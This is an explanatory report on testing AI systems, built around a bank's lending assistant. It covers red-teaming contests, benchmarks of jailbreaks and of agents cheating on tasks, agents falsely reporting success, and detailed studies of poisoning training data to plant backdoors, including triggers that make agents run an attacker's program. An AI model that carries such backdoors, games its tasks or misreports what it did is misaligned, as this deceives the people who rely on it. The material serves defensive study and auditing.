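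The Decoder reported that every agent failed at least once in every category of harm. One attack made an agent open another patient's medical record. The Decoder gives an average success rate of 12.7 per cent, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4 per cent, so the two figures must be based on different ways of counting attempts. Most attempts failed on either figure, but Antares reports that attacks succeeded against nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts, so an attacker who can easily try again has a good chance of succeeding.

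NIST, the US government's standards body, describes such contests as "a unique way to assess how secure today's AI systems are" under pressure from attackers, and its AI centre, CAISI, has published research with Gray Swan based on one. But contestants concentrate on whatever earns a prize. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for new vulnerabilities in two models that anyone could download. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that the rules did not emphasise familiar harms, such as child abuse material or unhealthy attachment to chatbots. It was also unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had fixed them. A contest like this can find new attacks without showing whether old ones still work.

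Automated tools let testers run more attacks than they could by hand. Microsoft's team developed PyRIT, a free collection of attack software, because it had too many products to test manually. Testers give it a goal, and it can generate variations on a prompt, carry out known types of attack and score the answers. It can also repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. With such a tool, the bank's testers could try thousands of versions of one doctored payslip overnight.

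A program still needs someone to give it a sensible goal, and a faulty scoring method will produce thousands of faulty scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep people in charge of choosing risks, designing attacks on whole systems and defining new kinds of harm. Automation is weakest when it only replays a fixed list of old attacks. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk based on Gray Swan's contests, Zou warns that such tests create a false sense of security because the attacks don't adapt to the target. He also reports that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks transfer from one model to another, so an old list still has some value.

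In practice the methods depend on one another. Forbes' Bosnian edition reports in *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* that Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests to train an automated attacker called Shade. For the lending assistant, the bank could sensibly start by asking fraud specialists which harms to fear, then have a crowd look for unexpected ways to cause them, and then use software to measure how often each way works. It would then need the specialists again to check the software's scoring.

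### Comparing one model with another

The developers' own reports are little help to a bank that is choosing between models and wants to know which is hardest to attack. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic had reported tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one, and Google for none, while Meta relied on a different benchmark.

Outsiders can compare models more fairly by giving them all the same test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker must spend to reliably jailbreak each one for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Cost is a sensible measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that nobody can make a system unbreakable, and that defenders should aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

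The broadest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. Another involves no attacker. It gives agents 25 ordinary tasks and measures how often they cheat to complete them, which researchers call reward hacking. These are the results for three models that Gray Swan added in November:

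| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Other models did far worse, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating in 62.8 per cent of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on that benchmark. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best on prompt injection, where attackers compromised them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives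 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The bank would therefore have to decide which failure worries it most before using the tracker to choose a model.

iAfrica also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Part of the gap may come from what surrounds each model. A company that runs a closed model can add filters of its own, whereas a downloaded model has only the resistance it acquired in training until its new owner adds more.

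Gray Swan also publishes results from its crowd contests. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and covered 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Much of the difference between Nemotron's 11.4 per cent and the 94.3 per cent in the other test comes from the number of attempts. An attacker with an 11.4 per cent chance on each of 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 84 per cent of the time. The two tests also used different attacks, so their figures need not match.

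Gray Swan has business ties to many of the companies it ranks. Forbes names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the labs that use its services, and reports that co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A Gray Swan sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks.

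When it announced the tracker, Gray Swan (2026) said that it pays for its public evaluations itself, unlike the private ones, keeps full editorial control over the findings, and has a published policy to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia is a partner, and its poor result on prompt injection gives no sign of favouritism. Outsiders can examine the published results but cannot rerun the benchmarks exactly, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to stop developers training on them. Paying for its own tests means no laboratory buys a public score, but Gray Swan still has a commercial reason not to upset its customers.

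## How do testers check a model's outcomes?

An attack success rate measures how often attempts to make a model fail succeed. Most loan applicants aren't trying to make the bank's model fail, so the bank also needs to know how often the model gets ordinary applications wrong. It can use outcome testing, which compares the model's decisions with the actual or correct results.

Red teaming and outcome testing need different cases. Red teamers look for the worst case, so they try anything, keep what works and build on it. Outcome testers want typical cases, so they take every decision from some period or a random sample of them. Suppose analysts draw 1,000 of last year's applications at random, ask experienced loan officers to reassess them, and find 30 wrong recommendations. The error rate in the sample is 3 per cent, and because the sample was random, the rate for the whole year probably lies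 between 2 and 4 per cent. A red team that gets 30 bad answers in 1,000 attempts learns almost nothing about the error rate for ordinary applicants, because they don't write the way a red team does.

Random sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If one application in 100,000 contains the phrase that triggers a backdoor, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

### Effective challenge at banks

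Banks tested models against outcomes long before they had chatbots. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. The fullest guidance was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7.

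Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", or "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get the bank to act on them. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and so does red teaming. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model has an incentive to approve it. One who knows nothing about lending will miss mistakes that a loan officer would spot. One with no influence may find a serious fault, but the bank can launch the model anyway.

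The regulators wanted validators who had not built or used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. They could still be the bank's own employees, which limits how much outsiders can rely on their approval. The regulators were also wary of relying on users to criticize a model, because users seldom object to errors that benefit them. For example, a sales manager who earns commission on each loan is unlikely to complain that the model approves too many.

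Under SR 11-7, validators examined whether a model's design and data made sense, monitored the model in use, and tested its outcomes, which the regulators called outcomes analysis. Monitoring included recording overrides, the cases in which staff ignored or reversed the model's output. If loan officers often overrule a model and usually turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding.

Back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, compares a model's forecasts with results from a period that the developers did not use to build it. Developers can adjust a model until it fits old records, so a good fit to those records is weak evidence that it forecasts well. The Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept a test on records set aside during development as a substitute for back-testing. Such records often come from the same years as the rest, so a model built only on data from a boom may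 look accurate on them without having been tested in a downturn.

Back-testing a model's predictions about five-year loans takes five years, so the regulators asked banks to supplement it with early-warning measures. For a loan, these might include missed payments in the first three months.

### When 260 borrowers default instead of 200

Suppose the bank uses a separate statistical model to predict defaults. The model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 4 per cent chance of defaulting within a year. The bank therefore expects 200 defaults, but at the end of the year it counts 260.

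Some difference is normal even when a model is right. If each borrower's default is independent of everyone else's, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total usually differs from 200, is the square root of 5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 14. The total should then fall between about 172 and 228 in 19 years out of 20. Chance is a poor explanation for a total of 260, which is more than four standard deviations too high. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high about once in 50,000 years.

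But borrowers do not default independently. When a large employer closes, many of its workers miss payments in the same month. Even a correlation of 0.001 between each pair of borrowers would raise the standard deviation from 14 to about 34, because 5,000 borrowers form more than 12 million pairs. The total of 260 would then be less than two standard deviations too high, which is unusual but plausible. The analysts should check whether the extra defaults cluster in one town, trade or month before they conclude that the model is wrong.

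Testers also can't tell the cause from the total. The model may have left out something important, or the bank may have relaxed its lending rules after the developers finished. A fraud ring with 60 stolen identities would produce the same total. Outcome testing can therefore give the first sign of an attack that the red team missed, but only after the bank has lost the money.

A total that matches the forecast can be misleading too. Suppose that 200 borrowers default, exactly as predicted, and the analysts then split the figures by type of employment:

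| Borrowers | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 2,500 | 100 | 60 |
| Self-employed | 2,500 | 100 | 140 |
| All | 5,000 | 200 | 200 |

For a group of 2,500, the standard deviation is about 10, again assuming independence, so each forecast is wrong by about four standard deviations. The errors cancel in the total, but the bank still overcharges or rejects salaried applicants who would have repaid, and lends to self-employed people who cannot repay. Analysts should choose the groups before they look at the results, because anyone who tries 20 ways of dividing the borrowers will probably find a suspicious gap by chance.

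The bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so its repayment records can't show whether the model wrongly rejected good applicants. The bank could approve a small random share of the people its model would reject and see whether they repay, but this would cost money. It could also ask the credit agency how rejected applicants fared with other lenders, though that leaves out people who found no other lender.

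### The Epic sepsis model

In a well-documented case from medicine, outsiders tested a model that was already in wide use. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

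At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It was most useful for the 183 flagged sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis.

Much of the disagreement with Epic came from how the outcome was defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. Singh's team used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after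 a clinician had acted. He said Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients, though its analysis was not wrong.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. The choice of threshold can't explain the area under the curve of 0.63, because that measure takes every threshold into account. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed patients. The complaint about tuning is more reasonable, since hospitals differ a great deal.

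Epic released a redesigned model in August 2022 and adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. The study may not have prompted these changes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients, across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Some of the 2021 researchers also worked on this study. The new model scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. All four systems had first tuned the new model to their own past patients, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came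 from tuning and how much from the redesign.

The improved model still raised many false alarms. When each health system set its threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

The result also depends on how researchers count. At Michigan, 13 per cent of alerts were correct when researchers counted each patient once. This fell to about 2 per cent when they counted every 15-minute score separately and required sepsis to follow within four hours.

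A model in use can influence the outcomes that testers measure it against. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis in the 2026 study. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the model look more accurate than it is. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version came into use, which is somewhat reassuring.

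According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. The researchers had the competence and incentive to challenge the model, but no authority over the hospitals that kept using it.

### The 2026 revision

American bank regulators have since loosened their guidance. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion.

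The agencies kept effective challenge and outcomes analysis but describe them in much less detail. They dropped the passages on override analysis and early-warning measures, and mention back-testing only briefly. Challengers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. But the accompanying text, the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

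Orrick reports complaints that the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than its drafters intended, especially for small banks, which is a fair reason to simplify it. But separate reporting lines were one of the few signs of independence that an outsider could easily check. To judge how rigorous a review is, an outsider has to read it.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces material such as text, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 therefore covers the bank's default predictor but not its lending assistant, which is built on a language model. The agencies still expect banks to work out suitable controls for excluded systems, but the bank has no specific guidance on validating the lending assistant, which is the harder of the two systems to understand.

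The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on what the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator, and notes that it creates no new expectations for banks. The framework covers testing and independent review. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or if updates and new prompts change its behaviour.

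### What counts as an outcome for an agent

A model that predicts loan defaults produces a number that analysts can later compare with a repayment record. An agent makes changes, and usually then describes what it did. Suppose the bank lets its assistant manage existing loans, and a customer asks it to move her repayment date from the 1st to the 15th. The assistant replies that it has moved the date. The outcome is the date now stored in the loan system. The reply is only a claim about that date, and a language model can produce the same reply even after the system has rejected the change.

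To test this, the bank can build a copy of the loan system and fill it with invented customers. Before each run, testers write down which records should be different at the end. They then give the assistant its task and compare the whole database with what they wrote. If they checked only the repayment date, they would miss an assistant that had moved the date correctly but also cancelled the customer's direct debit. Some requests should change nothing, such as those from someone who is not the account holder.

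A database comparison misses some of what an agent does. Emails and payments leave the system, so testers need dummy versions of the mail server and payment network that record whatever arrives. An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way, perhaps by opening another customer's file to find an example of the form. Reading that file wouldn't change the loan records, but an access log would show it.

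The log has to come from the loan system itself, because a log written by the agent is still only the agent's own account. The OCC's examiners may look for similar records. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework's considerations include records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions.

Testers should still keep the agent's own reports, because a false report of success does harm beyond the failure itself. A customer who learns that the change failed can call the bank, but one who wrongly believes it succeeded may miss a payment. If the agent reports success in 98 of 100 runs and the database shows the right result in only 91, at least seven of those reports were false.

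## How can training data be examined for tampering?

Outcome testing will probably miss a backdoor, so testers can look for the tampering itself in the training data or the finished model. This requires far more access than a customer has, as well as knowing where all the data came from.

### From web page to trained model

Suppose the bank built its lending assistant from a downloaded language model. The model's developer first trained it on a vast amount of web text, a stage called pretraining. The bank then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a much smaller set of conversations, ratings and old loan records.

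Strangers can insert text into pretraining data because anyone can write on much of the web. Earlier researchers showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy lapsed web addresses that a dataset still listed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a broader route, reader comments under articles. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. To avoid harming real sites, they planted comments in archived copies and ran these through the filters used to build a public training dataset.

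About 72 per cent of the planted comments survived when software extracted the plain text from each page. Of the pages that remained, 5.5 per cent passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13 per cent, the estimated chance that an attempt on a random page would put text into the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which a program that posts automatically could do. Planting text through online advertisements failed because the archive saves each page before its advertisements load. Other developers use different filters, so the estimate may not hold for them.

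Fewer people handle fine-tuning data, but each has more influence over it. Contractors write many of the sample conversations, and a dishonest contractor would not need to get past any web filter. Loan records carry labels such as "repaid" or "defaulted". A corrupt employee who changed the labels on certain loans could teach the assistant that a fraud ring's applications are safe. Researchers call this label flipping. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, label flipping degrades overall performance, whereas a backdoor leaves performance on clean inputs intact.

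Staff also use software to filter, label and enter data. Grzelak and colleagues warn that companies often build these tools themselves with weak security, and want red teams to attack them too. This is ordinary cybersecurity work. A tester who can log in to the labelling tool with a stolen password could poison the model without knowing anything about machine learning.

The downloaded model brings two further risks. Its weights may already contain a backdoor from someone else's training data, and its file may contain code that runs as soon as the bank opens it. Grzelak and colleagues recommend formats such as Safetensors, which hold only the weights and a description of them. These formats keep out hidden code but do not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

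### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, using what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to date. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

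The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). It used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double the usual amount of text. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. The team trained each of the 24 combinations three times, with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

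Every poisoned document began with a short stretch of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the results. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded.

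With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the normal training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest model. This more than twentyfold difference in the poisoned share of the data had no clear effect on the attack.

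The team then tried another backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published versions from different points in its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but their number again mattered most. A backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so a buyer who relied on benchmarks would have had no reason for suspicion.

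Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. When they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent at every dataset size tested. The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, had more effect than dataset size. Changing it raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90 in a set of 1,000.

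The fine-tuning result is probably more worrying for the bank than the pretraining one. The bank cannot control the web, but an attacker who plants a page there cannot be sure it will reach a particular developer, whereas a contractor who writes 90 of the bank's sample conversations knows whose model they are for.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors to different degrees. Pythia's backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps. In Llama, when the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training aimed at correcting the bad behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer who does not suspect a backdoor won't know that.

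The study has important limits. Gibberish does little harm, and models of 13 billion parameters are far smaller than the most advanced ones. The team did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The figure of 250 also applies to only one simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need many more examples.

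### Results since 2025

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both open questions, survival and complexity, on AI agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to write computer commands. Their backdoor made an agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining text and used clean data in the three later stages of training. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both this study and the 250-document one, so it is not a wholly independent check.

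The backdoor survived with 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text poisoned, and the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command in 50.9 per cent of single attempts. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, it did so at least once for 92.7 per cent of prompts. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which a user might type for innocent reasons. When the trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant, 32 attempts produced the command at least once for only 10.5 per cent of prompts.

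Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison. These are their results for the 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare trigger, after all the later training:

| Poisoned documents | Share of pretraining text | Prompts with at least one malicious command in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The team trained only one model at each level, which may explain why 2,500 documents appeared to work slightly better than 50,000. The attack failed completely in five other runs with 250 documents, across all three model sizes.

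Those failures are consistent with Souly and colleagues' results. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. Hu and colleagues also measured the result after extensive clean training, and it is harder for a model to learn to run a particular command than to produce gibberish. Still, 2,500 of the short documents had very little effect, even though they contained slightly more text than the earlier study's 250. The near-constant number in that study should not be read as a universal threshold.

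Graf and colleagues apply the figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues to web pages with planted comments. This assumption favors the attacker because the planted comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 pages would contain much less poisoned text than the documents Souly and colleagues used.

Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the agent study, success with the file-path trigger at the 0.1 per cent rate rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent of prompts for the smallest model to 92.7 per cent for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning models that had been poisoned to favour Citroën over Renault. Among their models, which had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the smallest kept about 40 per cent of the bias from poisoning, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The results could both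 be right, because a brand preference is a different kind of behaviour from a fixed command and the studies used models of different sizes. Neither study included a model as large as a frontier model.

### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

Suppose an auditor has access to all the training data for the largest model in the 250-document study. At 1,000 tokens per document, the 260 billion tokens would make 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A random sample of one million documents would contain about one poisoned document on average. The chance of missing all 250 is (1 − 1/260)²⁵⁰, or 38 per cent, so the sample has a 62 per cent chance of containing at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would need to sample about 3.1 million documents.

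Someone would still have to read the documents. At 30 seconds each, a million would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The reader must also recognise the poisoned ones. Random tokens look odd, but so does much of the text on the web, and many of the poisoned documents in the agent study looked like routine technical notes. If the reader recognises only half of the poisoned documents among the million, the chance of finding at least one falls from 62 to 38 per cent.

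Sampling is much better at finding heavy poisoning than light poisoning. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned document.

Software can check all 260 million documents, but it will raise false alarms. A filter that caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged only one clean document in 1,000 would flag 260,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. About 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false.

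An attacker usually has to repeat the trigger in many documents, so once an auditor recognises one of them, a simple text search may find the rest. This does not always work. Souly and colleagues cite an attack in which the trigger never appeared in the training data, because the attacker had calculated other text that taught the model to respond to it.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough to read in full. If the bank used 10,000 sample conversations, one person could read them in about 83 hours at 30 seconds each. An outside tester with limited time should probably start with the fine-tuning set.

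### Provenance records, hashes and signatures

An auditor can check the data's history instead of reading the data itself. Grzelak and colleagues advise companies to list every dataset and every tool that touches it, record how much they trust each dataset, and restrict who can change it. They also want provenance records to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave traces.

With such records, auditors could check who wrote each sample conversation, when it arrived, which filters it passed through and who has edited it since. They might find 300 conversations with no known author, or a batch of labels that changed at two in the morning. But even an accurate record doesn't establish that a known source was honest, since a poisoned comment can come from a respectable newspaper's website.

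Graf and colleagues suggest, but do not test, ways to use provenance against planted comments. Developers could separate comments from the articles above them, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one letter in the file produces a different code, and with modern methods, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The bank could calculate a hash for its loan records when it collects them and again just before training. If the codes match, the records are the same.

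A matching hash proves only that the data has not changed since someone calculated the original hash. If a corrupt employee flipped 90 labels on Monday and the bank calculated its first hash on Tuesday, every later check would pass. Hashes are therefore most useful when calculated as close as possible to the point of collection. They are particularly useful for datasets that list web addresses instead of containing the pages. If the publisher includes a hash of each page, anyone who downloads a page later can tell whether a new owner has replaced it.

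An intruder who can alter both the data and the list of hashes can make them match again. A digital signature helps prevent this. The person responsible signs the list with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the list has not changed. The auditor then knows who vouched for the data, though not whether that person examined it carefully. Anyone who steals the secret key can also sign an altered list.

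An outside auditor also needs evidence that the developer trained the model on the signed data, since the developer could present a clean, signed dataset and train on something else. The auditor would have to watch the training, inspect trustworthy logs of it, or repeat it, and repeating it is very expensive for a large model.

Governments now recommend many of these controls. In May 2025 CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on the data used to train and operate AI systems. It covers risks from data suppliers, maliciously altered data, and drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. The agencies advise organisations to track where data came from, check it with hashes in storage and in transit, authenticate changes with digital signatures, and search for anomalies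 before training. The guidance is voluntary and gives outsiders no right to inspect anything.

### Searching the data for anomalies

An anomaly search looks for documents that differ from the rest. It might flag strings of very unlikely words, hundreds of near-identical passages, or loan records whose labels do not fit their contents. Unlike a hash, it can find poison that was present from the beginning.

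Souly and colleagues note that filters which look for improbable words can produce many false alarms, because real data is full of oddities. Ordinary quality filters are not much help either. In the web-comment study, they removed almost 95 per cent of the pages with planted comments but also almost 93 per cent of the pages with genuine comments, because they were rejecting poor web pages whether or not anyone had tampered with them.

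Rewriting the data is sometimes more effective than searching it for tampering. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the poison signal from gibberish attacks and from attacks that relied on repeated instructions. But it preserved about two-thirds of the false claims that an attacker might want a model to learn, because a faithful paraphrase repeats the claim.

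In the agent study, the most successful poison was also harder to find. It described the malicious command in ordinary prose, as if documenting a normal procedure, whereas the weaker poison imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could recognise by their format. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 92.7 per cent of prompts after training on the prose version and for 3.2 per cent after training on the conversational one.

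People who already suspect a particular kind of tampering can search the data more effectively. In one experiment, auditors uncovered a model's hidden objective partly by searching its training data. The bank's auditors might start from the fraud ring's aim and look for any conversation in which the assistant waives a document check.

### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

Auditors often have no training data to search. A company that releases a model may keep the data secret, and an attacker may have deleted the poisoned part. Auditors can then examine only the model.

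Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to test how well this works. They assumed the auditor has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison. Some triggers were single words or phrases. In one group of models, the trigger was the subject of the conversation, and the model became hostile whenever a certain famous person came up.

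The simplest method worked best. The researchers added about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. Wherever the backdoor was effective, the planted trigger stood out. Three more sophisticated methods used the model's internal numbers to calculate likely triggers, but they found general-purpose jailbreaks and never the planted trigger.

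The researchers included the planted trigger among the successful method's candidates, which is help a real auditor would lack. An auditor who suspects a single-word trigger could try the model's whole vocabulary, but testing even 24,000 words on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers. Testing every phrase this way is impractical, since 24,000 words can form about 14 trillion three-word sequences. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. They add that poisoning made some models unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could give an auditor a reason to look more closely.

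Another approach examines how fine-tuning changed the weights, without trying to identify the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests such a detector on small models. The original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the models used to set the threshold. A version adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run.

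That is the strongest detection result here, but six clean models are too few to establish the detector's false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged a third of all clean models would still have about a 9 per cent chance of clearing all six. The margin between backdoored and clean models also shrank on other model families, and for one family the threshold depended on a single clean model. Sensitivity to the learning rate is a practical problem because the bank rarely knows how a stranger trained the model it has downloaded.

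A general loss of model quality might also be a sign of poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design trained on the same amount of text. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed *Cεᵃ*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data. Both *C* and *a* varied with model size and stage of training. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and did not measure whether any backdoor worked.

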